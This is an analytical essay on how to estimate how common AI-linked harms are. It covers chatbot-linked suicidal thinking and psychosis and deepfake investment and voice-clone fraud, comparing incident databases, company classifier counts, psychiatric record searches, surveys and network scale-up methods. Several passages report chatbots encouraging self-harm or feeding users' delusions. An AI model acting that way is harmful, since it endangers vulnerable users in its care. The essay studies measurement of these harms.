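The self-harm case study by Mengesha and colleagues concerns chatbot responses that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. They found two matching database entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimate that the actual scale was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

These numbers measure different things. Each entry is a published incident, usually one serious enough to attract a journalist or a lawyer. The millions are estimates of conversations. One distressed user could account for dozens of these conversations, and most of them presumably ended without injury, so 4 million is not an estimate of people or of crises.

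Entries rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while estimated conversations rose by about two-thirds. Taken at face value, a conversation was 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024, which is what one would expect if journalists had discovered the subject. But with so few entries, chance alone means the underlying growth in entries could be anywhere from roughly 1.3-fold to 55-fold, which is compatible with a constant reporting share or one that rose enormously.

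Mengesha and colleagues classified the harm as escalating in April 2026, but as mitigating in a later version of the study. Both versions cover the same two years, so the difference comes from the evidence and the way the team used it. The April version relied mainly on the OECD monitor, where matching entries had risen from 8 to 55, while the team estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots for emotional support had grown by about 40%. The number of victims described in the entries rose even more, from between 9 and 17 in 2024 to between 100,000 and 1 million in 2025, probably because some articles repeated OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

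Deepfake investment scams were even harder to assess. A search of the AI Incident Database found 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025, and the number of victims in the 2025 incidents could be anywhere from 23 to 970,166. The larger problem was measuring exposure, because scammers don't publish how many people they approach and people who ignore a fake video rarely report it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore call the trend unclassifiable, though they suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses. The April version had called the trend escalating, using a measure of exposure that hardly changed from year to year.

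They can classify voice-clone fraud only by using the whole population at risk as the measure of exposure, rather than the people scammers actually target. They consider this a weak denominator, and it is weak for judging whether the scams are becoming more effective. But it is the right denominator for estimating how common the fraud is, and that estimate only lacks the number of victims.

Mengesha and colleagues say that prevalence surveys and company data are needed to measure a harm that is common enough for a survey to detect easily, as with sexual deepfakes made without consent, or too diffuse or private for people to report. Their example of a private harm is chatbots and self-harm. So people who work with incident databases, including the founder of one, agree that reports can't show how common chatbot-linked crises are.

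### How much fraud goes unreported

In the Australian survey, 11.4% of respondents had fallen for an online fraud or scam in the past year, which usually meant paying money or handing over sensitive information. Voce and Morgan found that 13.7% of these victims made an official report to the police or to ReportCyber, the national reporting website. Among victims who lost money, 23.3% did. Only 4.0% reported to Scamwatch, the government's scam service. By comparison, Australians report about 75% of burglaries. About 40% of fraud victims told a friend or relative, roughly three times as many as made an official report.

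Victims who report are not typical of all victims, so a database of reports would contain too many business owners and too few people who felt embarrassed. Owners and managers of small and medium-sized businesses were nearly twice as likely to report a fraud as people who worked elsewhere (21.5% compared with 11.3%). Across all the crimes in the survey, victims who didn't report often thought the incident wasn't serious enough, feared the consequences of reporting, including embarrassment, or didn't know where to go.

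The survey's figures are hard to reconcile with official ones. Australia has roughly 21 million adults, so the survey implies about 330,000 official reports from fraud victims alone. ReportCyber received about 84,700 reports of all kinds of cybercrime in 2024–25. Some victims went only to the police, but police normally send people to ReportCyber. Panel members overstated either how often they were victims or how often they reported it. Voce and Morgan warn that results from an opt-in panel can't be generalised to the whole population. If 11.4% of adults were fraud victims, fewer than 4% of those victims can have filed a report with ReportCyber.

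The survey didn't ask whether a scam had used AI. Its only question about deepfakes was whether someone had made fake photos or videos of the respondent, and about 50 people (0.5%) said yes.

American complaint data have identified AI at least since the FBI added a section on it to its 2025 report on internet crime. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud that year, and about 4,400 of them, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI. But victims can mention AI only if they notice it, and a good deepfake goes unnoticed. About 62,000 of the complaints involved a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, so AI may have played a part in anywhere from 6% to 85% of the complaints.

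Estimating the number of victims from the number of complaints requires a reporting rate, and the available rates differ widely. Mengesha and colleagues use 4.8%, from American surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017, well before deepfake scams became common. The table below applies this rate and the two Australian rates to both sets of complaints, assuming one victim per complaint.

| Share of victims who complain | Victims if only the 4,400 involved AI | Victims if all 62,000 did |
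|---|---|---|
| 23.3% (Australians who lost money) | 19,000 | 270,000 |
| 13.7% (all Australian fraud victims) | 32,000 | 450,000 |
| 4.8% (older American surveys) | 92,000 | 1.3 million |

Given about 260 million American adults, the figures range from 1 victim in 14,000 people to 1 in 200. A scale-up survey would be attractive at the lowest rate but much less necessary at the highest, so complaint data aren't even enough to decide which kind of survey to run.

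### What companies must report by law

Legal reporting duties only partly solve the problem, although they don't depend on a journalist finding the harm. The EU's AI Act contains two such duties. Article 73 requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the two sets of reports, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

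American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be public. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has had to file a report under it.

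None of these laws would give a population rate, even if every company complied. Neither a 14,000-dollar loss to a deepfake advertisement nor a single psychotic episode comes close to the legal definition of catastrophic. Companies can also report only what they know, and a company may see a troubling conversation but not the hospital admission that follows. Analysts could calculate a crash rate for self-driving cars because regulators had defined which crashes count, the operators were known, and the miles driven could be estimated. When a fraudster clones a voice with freely downloaded software, there is no operator to file a report.

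## The case for direct surveys, company logs and health records

Counting through acquaintances and collecting reports both depend on somebody passing the news on. The alternative is to get the data from victims themselves or from organisations that hold relevant records. A fraud victim knows how much money they lost, a chatbot company stores the conversations, and a hospital records the illness. Mengesha and colleagues rank companies' transparency reports alongside official records as the strongest kind of evidence. But a chatbot-linked crisis involves both a conversation and an illness, and usually no single organisation has a record of both.

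### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known company figures. The company estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some users in both groups.

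To produce such figures, OpenAI first writes a detailed guide to what counts as a sign of each problem. Its system then flags conversations that fit. The system can miss real cases or flag conversations that only look like cases, and the share it flags depends on both errors:

share flagged = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. OpenAI's announcement gives neither number, though the company may have adjusted for both. Suppose the system catches 80% of real cases and flags 0.07% of users. If it never flags anyone by mistake, the true share of users who show signs is about 0.09%. If it wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 users who show no signs, the true share is about 0.01%, a seventh as large.

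OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. If 1 person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99.9% of the time, screening a million people will flag about 100 who are ill and 1,000 who are healthy. The company warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

Each flag also seems to be based on little text. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the average user sends 30 messages a week, each flagged user sends about four such messages, or between two and six allowing for rounding. Four messages may be enough to recognise a severe delusion, but they could also come from a novelist or someone worried about a relative.

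A weekly share is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The share of users affected over a year would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the 2025 percentages still held, that would now mean at least 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with indicators of suicidal planning. But the percentages may have shifted, since the models, the safeguards and the users have all changed.

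Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that 131,484 of 4.5 million conversations, or 2.9%, were "affective", according to Bodner, Lim and colleagues in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*. That category includes coaching and relationship advice, so the figure is little help in estimating how common crises are.

### From a sign to a harm

Even a perfect classifier would count people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT rather than people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Some chatbot users with bipolar disorder will be manic in any given week. If one of them asks for help with a business plan, the conversation may show signs of mania that began days earlier. The chatbot may have made the mania worse, made no difference, or persuaded the user to call a doctor. The log includes the chatbot's replies, but it usually ends before anyone could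 tell what happened to the user.

This helps explain why OpenAI's figure is so much higher than Alexander's. His loose estimate was 1 case in 10,000 people a year, while OpenAI's is about 1 user in 1,400 in a single week. Both could be roughly right, because Alexander asked about psychosis that friends had noticed and connected with a chatbot.

The best argument for logs is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If an interviewer had asked her friends about chatbot-linked crises while she was alive, they could not have reported hers.

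Logs could also show trends if the classifier stays the same. But OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its tools keep changing. It could solve this by running the same classifier on conversations sampled from different years.

Deepfake fraud leaves no comparable log. A company that sells voice cloning may have the fake recording, and the victim's bank has a record of the payment, but neither company's records show that the fake voice led to the payment.

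### Who can see the logs

OpenAI decides which figures to publish, and outsiders can't check them without access to the conversations. Researchers therefore rely on users who donate their own. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian group, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals. Stanford researchers and others have analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, which lets them trace how a delusion develops over months. They found evidence that both the user and the chatbot contribute to it. But because the donors volunteered, their logs can't be used to estimate how common these delusions are.

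Governments could force more disclosure. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the start of 2026, calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Several states have also subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Investigators may get much better data this way, though they don't have to publish it. OpenAI has released more information itself, including a first report on teenagers' use in October 2026 (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026).

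A more promising approach would link conversations to medical outcomes. The University of California, San Francisco's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes the university's plan with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. Researchers could see whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the symptoms. The study could also show how often a flagged conversation belongs to someone who is ill, but it can't give a national rate because it will cover only patients.

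### Searching psychiatric records

An advantage of health records is that a clinician has examined the patient. But *The Parallel Consultation* points out that the records have no code for chatbot-linked psychosis, because it isn't an established diagnosis. Researchers have to search the notes for relevant words and then read the matching notes.

Aarhus University's *New research*, published in February 2026, describes a search of this kind in Denmark. The team searched 10.7 million notes from the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed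 38 of the patients.

Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The team withheld exact numbers for mania and several other problems because each involved fewer than five people. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

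The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same percentage as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first covers several kinds of possible harm to psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's covers signs of psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users in one week.

The Vanderbilt study's rate of 0.013% is more directly comparable with the Danish rate for delusions, which is 0.020% (11 patients). With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference. The similar results from two teams in different countries are somewhat reassuring, but both teams relied on what staff happened to write down.

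### How much the notes miss

Staff in Denmark didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and patients may not bring them up. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21. In that survey, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and 63.3% of those users had not discussed it with anyone.

The Danish records seem to miss most chatbot use. Only 126 patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites general surveys which suggest that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. Even if just 10% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any reason, the notes would mention it for only about 1 user in 43. Multiplying the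 38 cases by 43 would be wrong, because a doctor is much more likely to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than one that helps with homework.

Search terms also affect which cases are found. In the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. The Danish search also included "chatbot", but it could still have missed notes that mentioned only another product or "AI".

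Counting every note that mentions AI would instead overestimate the harm. The Vanderbilt team found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Seventeen had neutral interactions with it, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot. Someone can believe that an AI is controlling the television without ever having used one. Counting all 73 would have given 2.6 times the correct number.

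Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he seems right that the records miss cases. But the 38 cases are a minimum only for harms that appear linked to chatbots, because some of these patients might have become just as ill without one.

The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, and the search ended about two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The 38 cases therefore amount to at least 1 in 92,000 inhabitants a year, and the 11 cases with delusions to at least 1 in 320,000. Both rates are well below Alexander's loose estimate of 1 in 10,000, but they don't contradict it, because the records leave out people who never saw a psychiatrist and patients whose chatbot use nobody wrote down.

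Health records might also correct an exaggerated impression from the news. Psychiatrist John Torous says in Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from what people read in the press. But doctors who don't ask about chatbots won't notice many cases, so their experience is weak evidence that cases are rare.

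Østergaard wants clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients. If every clinic asked the same question at the first appointment, records could give a good count of cases among psychiatric patients. The number of recorded cases would jump when clinics introduced the question, and researchers would have to start a new trend from that point. Østergaard already attributes part of the rise in the Danish records to growing awareness among staff.

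Health services control access to these records. The Danish region's legal office approved the study and waived the requirement for patients' consent, but the law doesn't allow the team to share the data, so other researchers can't re-read the 38 cases. They can repeat the method elsewhere, and South London and Maudsley, a British mental-health trust, lists a similar project using anonymised records. Health records are of little use for estimating deepfake fraud because, although some victims become depressed or anxious, most have no reason to tell a doctor how they lost their money.

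### Asking people about themselves

A survey can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist, and researchers can run one without a company's permission. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, recruiting them through the paid research platform Prolific. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they had 952 people, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

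They divided these users by their scores on a standard questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis. A high score means that a clinician should take a closer look, and is not a diagnosis. They then asked how far respondents agreed with 16 statements about AI. These four show the range:

| Statement, paraphrased | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
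| AI tells me things only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Others are using AI to harm me | 13.7% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| AI is basically an attempt by the powerful to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 19.3% |

One strength of the statements is that a respondent can agree that an AI sends private messages without accepting that this is a symptom. People with delusions often don't think they are ill, so asking whether they have had a psychotic episode would miss many of them.

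But agreement doesn't amount to a crisis. The last statement is close to an ordinary political opinion, and someone who has received a cloned-voice scam call could truthfully agree that others are using AI to harm them. Among users, 5.9% agreed with even the least popular statement, about 590 times Alexander's loose rate for psychosis. Buck and Maheux say their data show neither harm nor benefit. They measured how many young people have experiences that could matter, in a sample that probably uses online tools more than most.

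A British survey also asked about harm. Bodner and colleagues report that 37% of its 2,000 respondents used AI for mental health, and that 11% of those users said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. These figures imply that about 4% of British people aged 16 and over, or more than 2 million, have had such an experience. That would be about 400 times Alexander's loose rate, and it is hard to believe that so many cases of what a psychiatrist would call psychosis have gone unnoticed.

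The other answers in the same survey are suspiciously similar. Among people who used AI for mental health, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, 11% said it had left them more anxious or depressed, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One would expect anxiety to be much more common than psychosis. The same badly affected people may have reported all four problems, or some respondents may have agreed with whatever was on the list, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

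### Why false yes answers matter so much

OpenAI's problem with false positives also affects direct surveys, where a few careless answers can outnumber the real cases of a rare harm. The table shows how quickly this gets worse as the harm becomes rarer, assuming that every real victim answers correctly:

| True rate | Share saying yes if 1 in 200 non-victims err | Real cases among them | Share saying yes if 1 in 1,000 non-victims err | Real cases among them |
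|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 67% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 17% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% | 2% | 0.11% | 9% |

With the higher error rate, a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000 and one that affects 1 in 10,000 would produce almost the same survey result. A larger sample won't help, because the number of false answers grows along with the number of real ones.

An error rate of 1 in 200 is a reasonable assumption. Of the 1,003 people in the survey by Buck and Maheux, 44 (4.4%) failed at least one of two attention checks. Removing them helps, but some careless respondents will pass both checks. Suppose that 8 of the remaining 846 users, about 1%, answered at random. Two of the five possible answers counted as agreement, so these 8 people would add about 3 false cases to each statement. This hardly matters for the statements in the survey, since even the least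 popular had 50 people agreeing. But if a harm affected 1 person in 10,000, we would expect fewer than 0.1 real cases among the 846 users, compared with about 3 false ones.

Automated respondents could make this worse. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI bots may produce between 30% and 50% of the responses in some online surveys. They also found that reported use of AI for mental health averaged 19% in polls that verified respondents' identities, compared with 35.8% in other online polls. Bots may explain part of that gap, although the polls also covered different countries and asked different questions.

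Defenders of direct surveys can reply that interviewers can check a yes answer by asking what happened, when, and whether a doctor was involved. Someone reporting on an acquaintance can answer fewer of these questions. If the follow-up questions removed 90% of the false cases, an error rate of 1 in 200 would fall to 1 in 2,000. Two-thirds of the yes answers would then be true for a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, but five out of six would still be false for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

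### Surveys of deepfake fraud

Fraud is easier to survey than psychosis because victims know that they lost money and roughly how much, but they are less likely to know whether the scammer used AI. AISF, Netsafe and The Light Project's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) includes a survey of 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, in which one in nine reported exposure to deepfakes. That figure covers far more than fraud, and much of the concern in New Zealand is about fake sexual images.

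According to the same work, AI-enabled scams are the largest category of AI-related harm reported to Netsafe's helpline. About 3 in 1,000 reports mentioned generative AI in 2024, compared with 14 in 1,000 in the first half of 2026. AISF, Netsafe and The Light Project warn that the helpline data miss victims who never realise AI was involved, and a survey would miss them too.

Victims can also blame AI for scams that didn't use it. Suppose that 1,100 of 10,000 adults were scammed in the past year, which is close to the Australian survey's rate, and that 55 of the scams used a deepfake. If half of those 55 victims realise it, and 5% of the other 1,045 wrongly blame a deepfake, about 80 people will report one. That total is 45% too high, and only about a third of the 80 are right. Researchers can reduce this problem by first asking whether somebody impersonated a person the victim knew or trusted,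 and then asking what made the victim suspect AI. The answer to the first question would be useful even if victims couldn't answer the second.

Surveys can also measure how many people scammers approach. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining scam-exposure rates from surveys with census data to estimate how many people encounter voice-clone fraud. Far more people receive such calls than lose money to them, so a survey needs fewer respondents to measure exposure than to measure losses.

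The sample size needed to count victims depends on how common they are, which nobody knows. A survey has to find about 43 victims to bring the margin of error down to 30%. The American complaint data were compatible with anything from 1 victim in 200 adults to 1 in 14,000. Finding 43 victims would take about 8,600 interviews at the higher rate, fewer than Voce and Morgan conducted in Australia, and about 600,000 at the lower rate.

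## Do acquaintances learn of the harm?

Transmission error shrinks the basic estimate in exact proportion to visibility:

basic estimate = true rate × visibility

If 30% of a victim's acquaintances know about the harm, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 appears as 3 in 100,000. Dividing by 0.3 corrects the estimate, but researchers need a way to find out what share of acquaintances know.

They can't get it from the survey itself. In the model by Maltiel, Raftery and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Population Size Using the Network Scale Up Method*, the expected number of reports from one respondent is:

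network size × visibility × (group size ÷ population)

Survey answers depend on the product of the group's size and its visibility, meaning the share of acquaintances who know about the harm. A harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 and is known to 30% of their acquaintances produces the same average answers as one that affects 3 in 100,000 and is known to all of them. More interviews won't separate size from visibility, which is why Maltiel and colleagues found that outside information about visibility greatly improves the estimates.

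Low visibility also uses up the method's main advantage. Each victim produces as many potential reports as there are people who know about the harm, so that number is also how many times more reports a scale-up survey collects than a direct survey of the same size. The table assumes a true rate of 1 in 10,000, 600 acquaintances per person and 2,000 interviews, among which a direct survey would find an average of 0.2 victims:

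| Visibility | People who know about each victim | Basic estimate | Expected reports | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 1 in 10,000 | 120 | None |
| 30% | 180 | 3 in 100,000 | 36 | × 3.3 |
| 10% | 60 | 1 in 100,000 | 12 | × 10 |
| 1% | 6 | 1 in 1 million | 1.2 | × 100 |
| 0.2% | 1.2 | 1 in 5 million | 0.24 | × 500 |

Small errors in measuring visibility matter more when visibility is low. Measuring 31% when the truth is 30% hardly changes the final estimate, but measuring 2% when the truth is 1% halves it.

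### The game of contacts

*The Game of Contacts*, by Salganik, Mello and colleagues, measured visibility by asking members of the hidden group what their acquaintances knew about them. In 2009 the researchers interviewed 294 heavy drug users in Curitiba, a Brazilian city of 1.8 million people. An earlier team had tried to find the acquaintances and ask them directly, but gave up because of the logistics.

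The interviewer shuffled 24 cards, each with a first name on it. The player drew one, for example Sebastião, said how many people of that name she knew, and picked up a toy block for each. She then placed each block in one of four squares on a board, according to whether that Sebastião used drugs and whether he knew that she did. The names gave a rough random sample of her acquaintances. Otherwise she might have listed the friends who came to mind first, who were probably the ones she had told. The 294 players placed blocks for 4,173 acquaintances.

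Visibility came to 76%, according to Haghdoost, Ahmadi Gohari and colleagues (2018), in *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction*. That would raise a basic estimate by only about a third. But these players had either injected drugs in the past six months or used drugs other than marijuana on at least 25 days in that time, which is hard to hide from people one sees regularly. Abortion is much easier to hide. Giorgio, Shiferaw and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Social Visibility of Abortions in Uganda and Ethiopia*, played the game with 670 women who had had one, and got far lower figures:

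| Group | Visibility | Correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drug users, Curitiba | 76% | × 1.3 | Haghdoost and colleagues |
| People who inject drugs, Iran | 54% | × 1.9 | Haghdoost and colleagues |
| People who inject drugs, Georgia | 40.5% | × 2.5 | Haghdoost and colleagues |
| Men who have sex with men, Tbilisi | 26% | × 3.8 | Haghdoost and colleagues |
| Women who had an abortion, Uganda | 16.6% | × 6.0 | Giorgio and colleagues |
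| Women who had an abortion, Ethiopia | 11.4% | × 8.8 | Giorgio and colleagues |
| Women who had an intentional abortion, Iran | 8% | × 12.5 | Haghdoost and colleagues |

Within these averages, acquaintances who belong to the group are much more likely to know than those who don't. *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation* found that in Iran 88% of fellow injectors knew about a person's drug use, compared with 40% of other acquaintances. The counts from Uganda show a gap of similar size. Among contacts who the player believed had had an abortion, 54% knew about the player's own, compared with 9% of the rest.

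The lower figure is probably the better guide for AI harms, because drug users buy from each other and inject together, while people deceived by a cloned voice don't meet other victims that way.

The answers are also secondhand, because a player can only say what she thinks Sebastião knows. In Uganda and Ethiopia, most women seem to have taken "does she know?" to mean "did I tell her?", and many couldn't say who had heard through gossip. But only about 57% of the women who reported an acquaintance's abortion in the Ethiopian scale-up survey that Giorgio and colleagues wanted to correct had heard of it from the woman who had it. The game therefore underestimated visibility, which made the correction too large. It raised Uganda's rate from 21 abortions per 1,000 women a year to 129, about three times what other research suggests. Leaving out the secondhand reports lowered the figure to 77,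 though the team had to use the Ethiopian share for Uganda.

### Adding a second sample

The generalised scale-up method, which Feehan and Salganik propose, makes such interviews a standard half of the study. Researchers survey the general public as usual and also draw a sample of the hidden group. They ask its members pairs of questions, such as how many widowers they know and how many of those widowers know that they inject drugs. The answers give the number of people who would report an average member:

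people who would report each member = adult population × (probe members who know ÷ total probe membership)

In the earlier worked example, 50 million people would have made 3 million reports of chatbot-linked crises, and the probe groups had 500,000 members, or 1% of the population. Suppose people who have been through a crisis say that, on average, 1.8 probe members know about it. Then an average of 180 people know about each case, and 3 million reports imply about 16,700 cases instead of 5,000. Dividing by 180 corrects for both visibility and any difference in network size, so researchers don't have to estimate the two separately.

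The probe groups have to be ordinary acquaintances, who are no more likely than others to know about the harm. Feehan and Salganik therefore warn against using drug counsellors to measure the visibility of drug users, and suggest that postal workers would do. For fraud, bank staff would be a bad choice for the same reason. People who were harmed also have to judge correctly what others know, and psychologists have found that people overestimate this, an effect called the "illusion of transparency". Even when they judge correctly, an acquaintance who knows may not mention the harm in the interview.

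A more serious concern is that people who agree to join the second sample may be unusually open. Researchers usually recruit through chains, in which each participant brings in others. The Curitiba study began with five drug users and paid participants about 10 dollars for each person they recruited, up to three. Chains can reach people who are on no list, but a recruiter has to know that a friend qualifies, so someone who has told nobody has almost no chance of being selected. Salganik and colleagues weighted their results because some participants were more likely to be recruited than others, but weighting cannot correct for people the chains could never reach. *Further Exploring the Public Health Implications of the Network Scale-Up Method* used a chain sample in the Chinese city of Taiyuan and estimated the visibility of people who inject drugs at 88%, which may be high partly because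 the chains missed people who had told nobody.

If the true visibility is 30% but an unusually open sample gives 60%, the corrected estimate will be half the true figure. The illusion of transparency also lowers the estimate. The correction is still useful, because an estimate that is half the true figure is better than one that is 30% of it.

Recruitment can go wrong in other ways. Health workers picked the first participants in Uganda and Ethiopia, so women who had gone to a clinic were probably overrepresented. The team cut off one fast-growing recruitment chain in Kampala after finding that it ran through networks of sex workers.

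Referral chains would hardly get started among victims of AI harms, because few victims know another. Researchers would probably turn to police files, helplines or support groups, where everyone has already told somebody. They could also look for victims in a large general survey, but that didn't work well for abortion. When women who admitted an abortion in household surveys said how many people they had told, visibility (the share of acquaintances who know) was 5.3% in Uganda and 2.3% in Ethiopia. Giorgio and colleagues got figures three and five times as high from the game of contacts, so the choice of technique alone can change the final estimate by that much.

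### Ratings of social acceptance

Teo, Prem and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the size of key populations for HIV in Singapore*, avoided a second sample altogether. They gave a questionnaire to 199 adults from existing health studies, who said how many people they knew in each group and how socially acceptable they found the behaviour. The idea is that a gay man is less likely to come out to someone who disapproves. The model multiplies each respondent's expected number of reports by:

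e^(−β × points below the top of the acceptance scale)

The data determine β, which measures how quickly reports fall as disapproval grows. If β is 0.5, a respondent two points below the top of the acceptance scale should hear of 37% as many cases as a fully accepting respondent.

With a further adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, the model estimated that Singapore had 210,000 men who have sex with men (range 140,000 to 300,000), 72,000 clients of female sex workers, 11,000 people who inject drugs and 4,200 female sex workers (range 1,600 to 10,000). The estimate for female sex workers depends on very few reports, since none of the women surveyed knew a sex worker.

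The method is weakest at the top of the scale, where the formula makes no correction. This assumes that the most accepting respondents hear of every case. If they hear of only one in five, the final estimate is still five times too low. Acceptance may also reflect who people's friends are. Someone with many gay friends is likely to become more accepting, and the model would then count a real difference between social circles as a difference in what people hear.

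Haghdoost and colleagues report that a simpler version of the method, which also relies on ratings, produced a visibility of 111% for sex workers in Chongqing, China. This is impossible, because no group can be visible to more than 100% of its acquaintances. Giorgio and colleagues add that nobody has shown how strongly such ratings are related to what people hear.

An acceptance question is easy to add, but it is poorly suited to AI harms. Most people probably sympathise with a grandmother who sent money to a fake grandson, but she may still be too embarrassed to tell them.

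### How many people know about AI therapy?

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults in April 2026, provides some evidence on how far private use of AI becomes known. Six per cent said they had used AI for therapy, and 7% said they knew someone who had. Respondents could say yes to both questions.

If cases are scattered at random, the formula for yes-or-no answers can be turned round to give the number of people who know about each user:

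−ln(1 − 0.07) ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.2

An American with 600 acquaintances would have about 36 who had used AI for therapy. If only 1.2 of a user's 600 acquaintances know about it, visibility is 0.2%. If visibility were 30%, the average respondent would have known of about 11 users, and almost everyone would have said they knew of one.

The calculation is rough, but it would take a very large error to rescue a visibility of 30%:

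- Sampling error could put the number anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.4 people.
- Another 9% of respondents weren't sure whether they knew a user. Counting them all as yes raises it to 2.9.
- Use may be concentrated in certain circles. If those who said yes knew of five users each, it would be almost 6, for a visibility of 1%.
- YouGov describes the 7% as knowing "someone else", but the question asked about "anyone", so some users may have counted themselves. If they all did, only about 1% of respondents knew another user, and the number falls to about 0.2.

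The result also fits the survey of young Americans in which nearly two-thirds of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not discussed it with anyone. If the others told three people each, the average for all of them is 1.1 people. Having nobody to tell doesn't fully explain the silence, because a different survey, Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else to talk to*, found that the typical user has an alternative to the chatbot.

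Romances with chatbots appear to be better known. In the YouGov poll, 1% of respondents said they already had one, and about 6% knew someone who had had one, which implies that about six people know of each romance. Part of the difference may arise because people are reluctant to admit to an embarrassing habit. The calculation divides by the number who do admit to it, so underreporting makes the habit look more visible than it is.

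Using AI for therapy is usually uneventful, and a psychotic episode isn't. But to report a chatbot-linked crisis, an acquaintance has to know about both the crisis and the chatbot:

visibility = share who learn of the crisis × share of those who also learn of the chatbot's part in it

If half of a person's acquaintances hear about the breakdown and a tenth of those also hear about the chatbot, visibility is 5%. Thirty people would know about each case, and 2,000 interviews would produce about six reports at a true rate of 1 in 10,000. There would be fewer reports if people prone to delusions are also more likely to hide their AI use.

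### Whom fraud victims tell

Many victims of fraud keep it to themselves. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, questioned 8,369 people in 12 countries. In the average country, half of those targeted by a scammer hadn't reported it to anyone, even though the possible answers included relatives who would act on their behalf. That figure includes people who lost nothing and had less to report, and respondents may not have counted casually mentioning a scam as reporting it. In the Australian cybercrime survey, about 40% of fraud victims had told a friend or relative.

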